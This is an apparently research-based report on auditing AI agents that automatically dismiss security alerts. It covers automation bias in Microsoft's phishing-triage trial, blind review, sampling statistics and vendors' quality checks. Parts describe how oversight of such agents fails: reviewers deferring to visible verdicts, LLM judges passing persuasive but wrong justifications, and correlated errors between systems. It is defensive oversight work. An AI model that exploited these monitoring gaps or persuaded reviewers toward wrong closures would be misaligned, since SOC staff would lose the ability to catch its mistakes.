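To correct a wrong dismissal, a reviewer has to look at an alert that software has already judged harmless. Most tools show the verdict beside the alert, often with a written explanation, and the verdict can sway the reviewer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict with less checking than the evidence warrants. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The best evidence about security analysts comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft.

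### Microsoft's trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a language-model agent that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. According to Microsoft's documentation, the live product automatically dismisses an alert when the agent judges the email harmless and leaves the alert open for an analyst when the agent judges the email malicious.

Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and gave each of them 25 emails to classify as malicious or harmless. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had judged 11 of the 93 malicious. The analysts could examine screenshots, the text of the email, its web addresses and safe copies of its attachments. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, and they earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

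Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The Control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The Aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, and the emails the agent had judged malicious came first. The Blind group (59) had the same order as the Aware group but saw no verdicts and did not know an agent had sorted the emails.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono created mistakes for the analysts to catch. He took ten malicious emails, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation written for a harmless email of the same type. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the explanation for a genuine one. He also created five false "malicious" verdicts. Each analyst's 25 emails included one false verdict of each kind, along with four malicious and 19 harmless emails that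 had correct verdicts. He told the Aware group that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their emails.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts' error | Aware | Control (no verdict shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Missed it | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Not malicious | Missed it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | Flagged it | 14% | 35% |
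| Harmless | Malicious | Flagged it | 54% | 48% |

When the agent wrongly labeled malicious emails "not malicious", analysts who saw that verdict missed 46% of them, compared with 17% in the Control group. But trusting the agent also led analysts to wrongly flag far fewer harmless emails. The differences in the other two rows could easily be due to chance.

The Aware group did not automatically accept "malicious" verdicts. They rejected 46% of the false ones, and the Control group judged a similar share of the same emails (52%) correctly. The Aware group also spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the Control group did.

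The visible verdict may not explain the whole gap between 17% and 46%. In the Aware group, the wrongly cleared email always came after the first five emails, among 19 harmless ones, while in the Control group it could come anywhere. Analysts in the Aware group may have been less alert by the time they reached it. The Blind group saw the same order as the Aware group without the verdicts, so its results could separate the two effects. However, Bono's breakdown of errors includes only the Aware and Control groups.

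Much of the trust was also reasonable under the trial's scoring. Suppose an analyst was as accurate as the Control group and received 100 emails with a "not malicious" verdict, five of them malicious. The analyst would suspect about four of the five, but also about 33 of the 95 harmless ones, so only about 11% of the suspicious-looking emails would be malicious. Flagging one would earn 4 × 0.11 = 0.44 points on average, and accepting the agent's verdict would earn 0.89. An analyst who wanted the most points should have accepted the verdict unless an email looked unusually suspicious. In a SOC where a missed attack costs thousands of times more than a review, an 11% chance would be more than enough reason to flag the email.

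### Reviewers in other fields

Experts in other fields often resist wrong advice better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 they corrected their own mistake. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but when they followed it under time pressure, their estimates were further off. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it cannot be compared with Microsoft's 46%.

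Training may help reviewers resist wrong AI advice. In an identification task in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy West Point followed wrong AI advice in about 8% of easy cases, compared with 18% for the general public. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people who checked court documents with an AI's help caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

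Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who had no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, and five of the nine used online crowd workers with no such stake. When experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent. Microsoft's trial is an exception, since its participants were professional analysts doing familiar work for performance-related pay. In aviation, the interface can contribute to automation bias even among trained pilots, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

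### Productivity and recall

Bono reports that the Aware group identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group. The Aware analysts reviewed all 25 emails, but Bono calculated this figure using only their work on the emails the agent judged malicious, because analysts using the live product would review only those.

Bono attributes 83% of the improvement to closing the emails judged harmless, so that analysts don't review them, and 17% to the analysts' use of the verdicts and explanations. About one in 8.5 of the original emails was malicious, so a queue of only malicious emails contains 8.5 times as many of them per email reviewed. If a fifth of all emails were malicious and only 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts were correct, the improvement would fall to a factor of 3.1.

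The formula includes the agent's precision, which is the share of its "malicious" verdicts that are correct, but not its recall, the share of malicious emails it catches. An agent that wrongly closed half of all malicious emails could therefore get the same productivity score as one that closed none.

Bono calculated recall separately for the whole process, in which the agent closes some emails and analysts review the rest.

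| Assumed accuracy of the agent | Recall with the agent | Recall of the Control group | Difference after adjusting for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall of 100% | 88% | 79% | +13 points |
| Precision and recall of 80% | 70% | 79% | −4 points |

The agent wrongly closes a fifth of the malicious emails and the analysts catch 88% of the rest, which gives the 70% (0.8 × 0.88). The drop from 79% is not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the productivity gains come without any loss of protection. That conclusion is too strong, because the reported p-value of 0.497 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about seven. The estimated loss is also larger than the three points Bono had suggested as an example of an acceptable difference.

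The 80% assumption is probably closer to live performance than the agent's perfect score on the trial's emails. Bono writes that the assumption matches Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. The trial included only 11 malicious emails, and an agent that missed a fifth of malicious emails would still catch all 11 about one time in 12.

### Whether people should review what the agent cleared

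Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent has cleared, because analysts mostly agree with the agent and the reviews take a lot of time. Many analysts might welcome this. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, and most preferred tasks to be done entirely by people or entirely by software rather than shared between them.

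The Control group, which did not see the system's verdicts, caught 83% of the malicious emails that were falsely labeled "not malicious" for the Aware group. The problem may instead be that reviewers can see the verdict, in which case the SOC should hide it.

The trial's figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. It clears 882 emails, including 24 malicious ones. The Control group's results represent those of reviewers who cannot see the verdict.

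| Treatment of the 882 cleared emails | Malicious emails caught, of 24 | Harmless emails flagged | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review with the verdict visible | 13 | 120 | 26 |
| Review with the verdict hidden | 20 | 300 | 35 |

Reviewers who can see the verdict tend to agree with it, but they still catch about half of the agent's mistakes. When the verdict is hidden, reviewers catch seven more malicious emails, but they spend nine more hours and raise 180 more false alarms. If a review costs $10, as in the earlier example, reviewing with the verdict hidden pays off when a missed phishing email costs more than about $450 on average. With the verdict visible, the threshold is about $690. Neither estimate includes the cost of dealing with false alarms.

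Bono is right about the time. Analysts would need about 39 hours to judge all 1,000 emails without an agent, and blind review of every cleared email would take nine-tenths of that. A SOC that wants to keep most of the time savings can blind-review only a sample of the cleared emails.

The trial did not test this arrangement, because its Control group judged a short queue of emails rather than auditing closed alerts in live work. A fifth of the emails in that queue were malicious, compared with about 3% of the cleared emails in the example above. The agent had also originally classified the queue's emails correctly. Its real mistakes are likely to involve more deceptive emails, and blind reviewers might catch fewer than 83% of those.

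Both conclusions have other limits. The study comes from the company that sells the agent, and it covers only phishing. All the results on missed attacks depend on 11 malicious emails, shown repeatedly to different analysts. The false explanations were written for other emails, whereas a mistaken agent would write one to fit the email it was judging, which might persuade more people.

One table also seems to use the wrong units. It lists the Aware group's times as 2.8 seconds per malicious email, 1.8 seconds per harmless one, and 50.5 seconds for the "full corpus". These numbers would make sense if they were in minutes and the "full corpus" meant one whole queue, since five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 would take 50 minutes. The hours in the comparison above assume this reading.

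### Blind review in breast screening

Much more evidence about blind review comes from breast cancer screening, where two readers often examine each woman's X-rays. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covered 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres. For about a third of them, the computer system hid the first reader's decision from the second.

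Second readers agreed more often with a first reader's request for further tests when they could see it. Among women attending for the first time, they agreed in an estimated 74.7% of cases when the first decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. When the first reader had cleared a woman, the second reader asked for further tests in about 2.3% of cases, whether or not the first decision was visible.

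This is the opposite of the pattern in Microsoft's trial, where analysts followed clearances but not alarms. The difference may lie in how much the second judge could learn from the first decision. Screening readers clear about 95% of women, so one reader learns little from another's clearance. Microsoft's analysts wrongly flagged a third of the harmless emails when they worked alone, so they had more reason to rely on a verdict.

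In England, hiding the first reader's decision from the second made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. The reduction in further tests is also uncertain, because the centres chose whether to hide decisions. First readers asked for fewer tests too when the second reader was blind, although this could not have affected them. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study that showed a clearer benefit. Screening found 83% of cancers with blind second readers and 76% without, but more women had biopsies that turned out to be benign when the second reader was blind.

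An independent second review can catch much that the first one missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screenings, in which the first readers' decisions led to the detection of 616 cancers. The second readers, who could not see those decisions, recalled another 612 women for tests, and 82 of them had cancer, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. The study had no group of second readers who could see the first decision, so it shows the value of adding a second reader but not whether blinding contributed to it.

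To keep reviewers from knowing the system's verdict, a SOC would have to hide more than the verdict. Microsoft's phishing agent assigns each alert to itself, adds an "Agent" tag to the case, writes an explanation and marks harmless alerts as resolved. A reviewer who opened the case in the normal way would see the outcome. The SOC would need to give the reviewer a copy of the evidence without those fields. It should also mix in some alerts that the software escalated, because a reviewer who knows that every alert was closed also knows the verdict.

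The software can hide its verdict until the reviewer has recorded a decision. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide first made them rely less on wrong advice. But *ContextBuddy* (2025), which describes a tool for investigating network alerts, says this can also make experienced analysts ignore good advice. This risk matters less in an audit, because the SOC can keep the reviewer's first answer as a separate record even if the reviewer later changes it.

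### Explanations and displayed confidence

Blind review is less practical for urgent escalations, where an analyst needs to know immediately why the software raised the alarm. *Trusting the Tool* summarises mixed evidence on whether good explanations help people notice when AI is wrong, as many designers hope. Explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

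Some explanations are hard to check. Microsoft's agent cleared one email partly because "the content aligns with legitimate marketing practices", and an analyst would have to judge the whole email again to test that claim. An explanation that named the sender's domain and the contract under which the sender writes to staff would be much quicker to verify. The Aware group saw verdicts and explanations together, so the trial cannot show whether the false explanations added to the 46% of missed emails.

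Showing reviewers a written analysis along with the verdict does not necessarily help them. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants received advice from an AI model while predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Adding a language model's written analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four displays in a simulated alert queue. The 24 participants, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, each judged four alerts with each display.

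| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The third display might tell the analyst that the alert would have a lower priority if its source address were not on a list of known threats. This gives the analyst one fact to check, which may be why the display did better than written reasons alone. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically. Rajhans still recommends written reasons as the main display for junior analysts, with the third display as a backup, which seems backwards.

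Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, acknowledges that the study is too small to settle which display is best. No participants worked without AI, so the study does not show that any display was better than no AI. The results also do not separate alerts the AI got right from those it got wrong. A display could raise overall accuracy by persuading people to accept correct advice while making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

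There is even less direct evidence on how displayed confidence scores affect reviewers. Chowdhury and Tanvir claim that badly matched confidence displays make analysts miss more attacks. They designed a 40-participant study to test this but postponed it, citing limited resources and the need for ethics approval. Their published results come from a simulation that represented an over-trusting analyst by raising the escalation threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Missed attacks rose from 23,693 to 32,490 with one classifier, but only from 27,400 to 27,509 with the other. Because the simulation only changed the threshold, it doesn't show how people respond to a confidence score.

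Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people in a simulated SOC. Participants accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive, and frequent high-confidence verdicts sped up the shift to near-automatic acceptance. Those who saw a misleading recommendation early stayed distrustful even after the system improved. Malamas and Koutras do not say how many people took part, and not all of them were professional analysts. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some participants could have seen an early error. The findings are plausible but do not show how large the effects were.

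An alternative is to show evidence without a recommendation. *ContextBuddy* presents facts for and against each possible type of attack and leaves the classification to the analyst. Analysts then have no verdict to copy, though the software's selection of facts still influences them.

### When attacks are rare

Even without seeing a verdict, reviewers miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in people screening airport baggage and reading medical images. People who rarely find a target become more willing to say there isn't one.

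*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images, although they knew the percentage in advance. The miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common.

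Asking several people and taking a majority vote made this worse. If each person is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below 0.5. The students were right about 48.9% of the cancerous cells, so three votes would be expected to catch 48.4%, and larger groups fewer still. A SOC that asked three people to review a closed alert might therefore do better to reopen it if any of them was suspicious. That rule would catch more attacks but also produce more false alarms.

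Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an online platform where users compete to label medical images. A third of the images were test images, after which users learned the right answer. The rest were ordinary images, one-fifth of which showed cancerous cells. When one-fifth of the test images also showed cancerous cells, individual users missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the ordinary images. When half of the test images showed cancerous cells, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms. This change also raised the overall share of images showing cancerous cells from 20% to 30%, so the experiment does not show whether the feedback or the higher frequency made the difference.

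Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. When one-fifth of the test images were cancerous, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When users gave probabilities, the groups missed about 9%, with about 3% false alarms, after the researchers averaged the answers and corrected them against the test images.

Security analysts can search logs or phone a colleague before they decide, unlike the students and crowd workers who looked at cell images. But attacks among closed alerts are much rarer than 10%. On the earlier estimate for Sophos's system, only about 0.3% of closed alerts deserved an investigation, so a reviewer who read 100 of them would usually find nothing. A SOC could counter this by mixing in alerts from known attacks, telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, and asking for a probability with each decision. If it used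 the same proportion of test cases as DiagnosUs, reviewers would spend about a third of their time on alerts whose answers the SOC already knew.

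## Checking a sample of the closed alerts

A SOC that cannot review every automatically closed alert can review a sample and use it to estimate how many of the others were closed wrongly. Lawyers have argued in court for years about a similar problem. In a large American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, and keyword searches or software discard most files before a lawyer reads them.

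In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a drug-pricing case, the plaintiffs wanted the manufacturer to check a random sample of the documents its search had discarded. The manufacturer objected to the expense, but the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found the check reasonable and proportionate. The check measures "elusion", the share of discarded documents that are relevant. The equivalent in a SOC is the share of closed alerts that belonged to attacks, which is one minus the negative predictive value.

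The plaintiffs proposed a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of two percentage points, which requires sampling about 2,400 documents. That margin is 100 times the 0.02% closing threshold in the earlier cost example, so a SOC can use the lawyers' procedure but needs a larger sample.

### The steps of an audit

The audit starts with a list of every alert the software closed in a stated period, such as one day. The SOC should finalize this list before drawing the sample so that nobody can remove awkward cases later. It should also list the alerts that analysts closed and, where records survive, those that suppression rules dropped. Each of these three groups should be sampled separately.

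If a SOC audits only the alerts its software closed, it could miss alerts that analysts wrongly closed. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a similar problem in a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which 24 reviewers and a learning program searched 45,004 documents. A sample of the program's discards contained nothing relevant, which implied that the review had found 100% of the relevant documents, but an expert's check of a random sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64%. The reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents, which were not among the program's discards, and the program had then learned from those mistakes.

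ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* cites a 2024 comparison in which checking only the discarded documents overstated the share of relevant documents found, by 16 to 36 percentage points in five cases. Its author works for a company that provides such reviews and has advised plaintiffs, so he has an interest in stricter checks. But courts in lawsuits over Uber and over insulin prices refused to accept a sample of discarded documents alone.

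Once the list is complete, a program should draw the sample at random, giving every closed alert in a group the same chance of being picked. Reviewers who choose their own cases may prefer the ones that look interesting or quick to review.

The reviewers then judge the alerts without seeing the software's verdict. A SOC could mix closed alerts with escalated ones, adapting a procedure that courts have ordered for document review. In *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered that an expert judge 300 documents that the review had selected, mixed with up to 2,500 that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. An earlier order, described in ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost In re Broiler Chicken*, combines 500 documents that reviewers selected, 500 that they rejected and 2,000 that nobody had read.

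Reviewers need a third answer, "cannot tell", besides "attack" and "harmless", because some alerts will lack the logs needed to decide. Counting these alerts as harmless would make the software look more accurate than the evidence supports. The SOC can calculate the error rate twice, counting every "cannot tell" first as harmless and then as an attack, and report both results.

When a reviewer suspects that a closed alert belonged to an attack, a second person should investigate it with more time and evidence. That person should also recheck some of the alerts that the first reviewer called harmless. If the SOC rechecks only the suspicious ones, it will catch the reviewer's false alarms but not the attacks the reviewer missed.

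Even an expert's verdict can be wrong. In the Redgrave study, the expert found 73 relevant documents in a sample of 1,000. The researchers showed him the reasons a language model had given for selecting documents he had rejected, and he changed his mind about ten of them. If he was right to do so, he had missed at least 12% of the relevant documents. Cameron points out that the model's reasons may have been persuasive rather than correct, and that nobody tested whether the model could also have persuaded him to reject any of the 73. A SOC should therefore have the second reviewer judge blind too, and show the software's explanation only after both people have recorded a decision.

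If the audit finds a wrong closure, the SOC should deal with the attack first, then reopen other closures that involve the same detection rule, account or machine, or that the software closed for the same stated reason. These cases should not count towards the error rate, because the SOC chose them for being suspicious. Under the Virginia order, the assessment of a review depends on what it missed as well as how much, since missing a near-duplicate of a known document matters little. A SOC should similarly record whether a wrongly closed alert was the only one from its attack.

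### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers find no attacks in a random sample of *n* closures. If a share *q* of all closures were wrong, the probability of that result would be about

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The chance of finding no errors in a random sample of *n* closed alerts falls to 5% when the true error rate, *q*, is about 3/*n*. If the sample contains no errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is therefore about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for side effects that nobody has yet observed. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns surgeons not to assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong.

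If a sample of 300 closures contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the software closed 10,000 alerts that day, up to about 100 of those closures could still be wrong.

Such a sample may reveal little, as the earlier example of 10,000 alerts shows. Ten of those alerts came from attacks, and the program closed 8,993 alerts, including two of the ten. A random sample of 300 closed alerts would include neither of the two about 93% of the time. Even if the program had closed all ten, the sample would include none of them about 71% of the time.

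The limit rises if reviewers find wrong closures. It is about 4.7/*n* with one and about 6.3/*n* with two, or 1.6% and 2.1% for a sample of 300.

The limit is the highest rate that fits the evidence reasonably well, not the most likely one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the limit as a cautious estimate in later decisions can backfire. If a SOC put the 1% limit into the cost formula, it would conclude that closing any of these alerts was 50 times too risky, although the reviewers had found no errors.

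Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the sample with what is already known. If earlier audits found one wrong closure in 5,000 reviews, adding 300 clean reviews gives one in 5,300, or about 0.019%. This is reasonable only if the software and the alerts have stayed much the same. Ndichu and colleagues note that alerts change over time, which makes trained models less accurate, so old audits gradually become less useful.

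### When wrong closures are rare

If one closure in 10,000 is wrong, a SOC must review about 30,000 closures for a 95% chance of including at least one error. The reviewers must also recognise it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that researchers who find no side effects ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If reviewers miss a share *m* of the attacks in front of them, the number of reviews needed is about

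*n* = 3 / (*q*(1 − *m*)).

| Share of attacks that reviewers miss | Reviews needed | Cost at $10 a review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 17% | 36,000 | $360,000 |
| 46% | 55,000 | $550,000 |

Both figures come from the Microsoft phishing trial, in which analysts judged emails without a false "not malicious" verdict (17%) and with one (46%). They are only illustrations here, because nobody has measured how often reviewers miss attacks among closed alerts in a working SOC.

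The same limits apply when reviewers find no attacks in a sample. If they miss 46% of attacks, finding none in 300 closed alerts is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.9%, compared with 1% if they missed none.

At 300 reviews a day, 30,000 reviews would take 100 days. The daily workload depends on how thorough each review is. Analysts in the phishing trial who saw no verdicts spent about 2.4 minutes on an email, and at that speed 300 reviews take 12 hours. The median time for a thorough investigation in Prophet's survey was 45 minutes, and at that speed 300 reviews take 225 hours, which would fill an eight-hour shift for 28 analysts. A SOC with ten people must choose between a large sample of quick reviews, which may miss subtle attacks, and a small sample of careful ones.

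Finding a single error also leaves the rate uncertain. One wrong closure in 30,000 reviews is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 1.2 million and one in 5,400.

Estimating the false-negative rate from an audit is harder still, because it also depends on how many attacks the software sent to analysts. The Virginia order uses a calculation of this kind. For a SOC, the estimated number of missed attack alerts is the number of closures multiplied by the share of the sample that belonged to attacks. The false-negative rate is then

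missed attack alerts / (missed attack alerts + attack alerts escalated).

In the example with 8,993 closures, the program escalated eight attack alerts and its actual false-negative rate was 20%. If the 300 sampled closures contained no attacks, the estimate would be 0%. If they contained one, it would represent about 30 missed alerts, and the estimate would be 30/38, or 79%. A single day's audit would never give an estimate close to 20%, so the SOC would have to combine results from many days.

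The court considered finding 70% to 80% of the relevant documents consistent with an adequate review. In a SOC, the same rate would mean closing 20% to 30% of the alerts about real attacks.

Audits work much better for more common errors, such as closing an alert that an analyst would have investigated. By the rough calculation earlier, about 0.3% of the closures by Sophos's AACT were errors of this kind, so a sample of 1,000 closures would have a 95% chance of including one. A SOC could track the rate of these errors to notice quickly if its software was getting worse, but it would still not know how many of the closed alerts were attacks.

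### Reviewing the riskiest closures more often

A SOC can use stratified sampling to review more of the closures where errors are most likely or most harmful. It divides the closures into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Closures that involve critical servers, new types of alert or missing logs could go into a high-risk group.

An agent's search history may also help reviewers choose which closed alerts to check. AIDA, the design in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that required more evidence for closing alerts, received at least one empty search result in ten of its 225 attack investigations. It wrongly closed four of those ten alerts, but only three of the other 215. An empty result is therefore a useful warning sign, but it could flag a large share of all closures. AIDA averaged 1.17 empty results per investigation, nearly all of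 them while investigating harmless alerts.

Suppose the software closes 10,000 alerts, 500 of them high-risk. Reviewers check all 500 and a random 95 of the other 9,500. To estimate the total number of wrong closures, the SOC multiplies the error rate found in each group by the number of alerts in that group and adds the results.

If reviewers find ten wrong closures in the high-risk group and none among the 95 low-risk reviews, the estimate is ten wrong closures in 10,000, or 0.1%. Without weighting, the SOC would divide ten by the 595 reviews and get 1.7%, which is far too high because high-risk alerts are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting also makes the estimate sensitive to rare errors in the low-risk group. Each of the 95 reviews represents 100 closures, so one error there would raise the estimate from 10 wrong closures to 110.

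The 95 clean reviews don't prove much about the low-risk group. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/95, or about 3.2%, which is about 300 errors among the group's 9,500 alerts. A simple random sample of 595 from all 10,000 closures, with no errors found, would have given a limit of about 50 errors in total.

Stratified sampling is therefore useful mainly for finding and reopening wrongly closed alerts. If most of the errors are in the high-risk group, reviewing all 500 alerts in that group will catch far more of them than a random sample would. But if the SOC has misjudged which closures are risky, most errors will remain in the group it hardly checks.

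Regular sampling of the low-risk group gradually reduces this uncertainty. After 30 clean days at 95 reviews a day, the limit falls from about 300 wrong closures a day to about ten, if the error rate stays the same. The SOC should never stop these reviews completely, however many clean days it has had.

### Other ways to find wrong closures

Seeded alerts, which come from known attack activity, give faster answers because each one tests how the software handles an attack, whereas a random sample of 300 closures might include no attacks. If the software escalates all 300 alerts in a seeded set, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its false-negative rate for those kinds of attacks.

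The result applies only to attacks that resemble the seeds, and Canale's small model closed far more alerts for types of attack that were missing from its training data. Seeds also have to look real, because if they all come from an account called "redteam", the software may learn to escalate any alert that contains that name.

The SOC can also add seeded alerts to the reviewers' queue to measure how often reviewers miss attacks. If they miss 10 of 50, their miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 34%. This measured rate is a better basis for calculating sample sizes than a number taken from a phishing trial. The SOC should exclude the seeded alerts from its estimate of real errors and make sure that nobody isolates a working server because of one.

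In threat hunting, analysts search the logs for signs of an attack without waiting for an alert. They might look for a newly reported piece of malware on every laptop, or for administrators who logged in from unfamiliar machines. If they find an attack, they can check whether it set off any alerts and who or what closed them. Hunting can also uncover attacks that raised no alert, which an audit of closed alerts cannot find. But hunting does not give an error rate, because hunters look where they expect to find something, and an unsuccessful hunt may mean only that they searched for the wrong thing.

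Investigators can also check closed alerts after a confirmed incident. Once they know which machines and accounts the attacker used and when, they can list every alert these set off and count how many the software closed. In *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* (2026), Expel, an American company that runs SOC services, recommends recording closed alerts that later turn out to belong to an incident. It also advises looking for "near misses", incidents that analysts caught through a single alert. If the software had closed that alert, the SOC might never have learned of the attack.

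Tracing incidents back misses attacks the SOC doesn't know about. In Canale's simulation, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed every alert from 17 of 39 detected attacks. A SOC that examined only the other 22 would have found some wrongly closed alerts but none of the 17 lost attacks. Incidents reported by customers, the police or other outsiders are especially valuable to trace because the SOC may have closed every alert they set off.

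Tracing also depends on old records. A PCQuest interview with Aaron Bugal, a security executive at Sophos, recommends sending logs to protected storage where nobody can change them, because an attacker may try to destroy the evidence. The SOC should keep the software's verdicts and search results there too, or it may not be able to tell why it closed an alert.

A second system can check every closure, which people cannot. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes MESSALA, a language-model tool that evaluates written reports on security alerts. One report called an alert a false positive because the traffic was "confirmed to be used for business purposes". MESSALA flagged this because the report did not explain how the unusual characters in the traffic fitted normal business communication. An analyst could then ask for that explanation. But the tool evaluates how well a report justifies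 its verdict, so a wrong verdict with a persuasive justification could pass. The researchers also acknowledge that few SOC practitioners took part in their evaluation.

Two systems often make the same mistakes, especially if they use the same model or the same logs. The five agent designs in ALERT-BENCH each missed between 40% and 70% of the 225 attack alerts. All five missed the same 26 alerts, compared with about nine if their errors had been independent. They all ran on GPT-4.1 and had the same search tools, so a different model with access to other data might be a more independent check. Even then, agreement between two systems would not prove that a closure was right, because both may lack the same log.

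### Quality checks in working SOCs

Soldatov says Kaspersky's team double-checks about 10% of the Auto-Analyst's verdicts, focusing especially on missed attacks. If errors exceed a limit (he gives 2% as an example), the company retrains the model. Reviewers also use a tool that identifies which facts influenced a verdict. In one case, it showed that the model was classifying network traffic as suspicious regardless of the address it came from. Kaspersky also samples its human analysts' verdicts, which would help it catch the kind of error that the discard check in the Redgrave study missed.

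Kaspersky received 431,512 alerts in 2023. If the Auto-Analyst handled 30% of them and people checked a tenth of its verdicts, they would review about 13,000 a year, or 35 a day. If they found no errors in a year, the upper limit on the error rate would be about one in 4,300 verdicts, close to the 0.02% threshold. The much looser 2% limit for retraining would allow about 2,600 wrong verdicts a year at the same volume, compared with about 32,300 alerts that the company linked to real incidents. Soldatov does not say how many errors the checks have found or whether the reviewers can see the model's verdict.

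Expel uses acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing in which inspectors check a few items from each batch and reject the batch if too many are defective. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how the company applied an international standard, ISO 2859-1, to its analysts' work. On a typical day, analysts handled about 500 alerts. A program drew 20 at random, and an inspector checked each one against a fixed list. The day failed if the inspector found more than four defects. When quality is poor, the standard calls for larger samples.

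This check tests how analysts work. It doesn't audit automatic dismissal, because Expel's software had already reduced millions of events to those 500 alerts, and the sample covered none of the events it had filtered out. A defect could also be a missing step in an otherwise correct investigation. The sample would be far too small to test for wrong closures, since the day's work would still pass about 96% of the time if one alert in ten had a defect.

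By 2026, Expel reported that AI helped it assess all of its analysts' work instead of a random sample. That removes the uncertainty of sampling but leaves the question of how often the AI's assessment is wrong. Expel still wants people to review the findings and decide what to change.

Wirespeed, which sells software that automates alert triage, is much less tolerant of missed attacks. Reynolds writes in *AQL* that one missed escalation in a sample fails the whole batch. People then review every case in the batch, and the company emails all users at the affected customer. This is a sensible response, but it happens only if the sample contains an error. In an example from Wirespeed's *AQL for Cyber*, inspectors draw 20 alerts from a batch of 100. A batch with one wrong closure would pass four times out of five. The batch would need 13 wrong closures for the sample to have a 95% chance of including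 at least one.

Sophos's autonomous systems close more than half of the cases in its monitoring service, according to PCQuest, and analyze a case further when an earlier stage's confidence is too low. The article, which draws on the interview with Bugal, describes the first 90 to 180 days after a SOC introduces such a system as especially important for reviewing its decisions. People should check completed investigations to see whether the system classified the alerts correctly and took appropriate action. The article gives no sample size or acceptable error rate.

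The number of reviews matters more than the number of days. If reviewers find no wrong closures in 180 days, the upper limit on the rate of wrong closures would be about one in 1,200 at 20 reviews a day, or one in 18,000 at 300 a day. A SOC can reduce the daily sample after a good start. It should return to the larger sample whenever it changes the model, the model's instructions or the logs the model can search, because the earlier reviews tested a different system.

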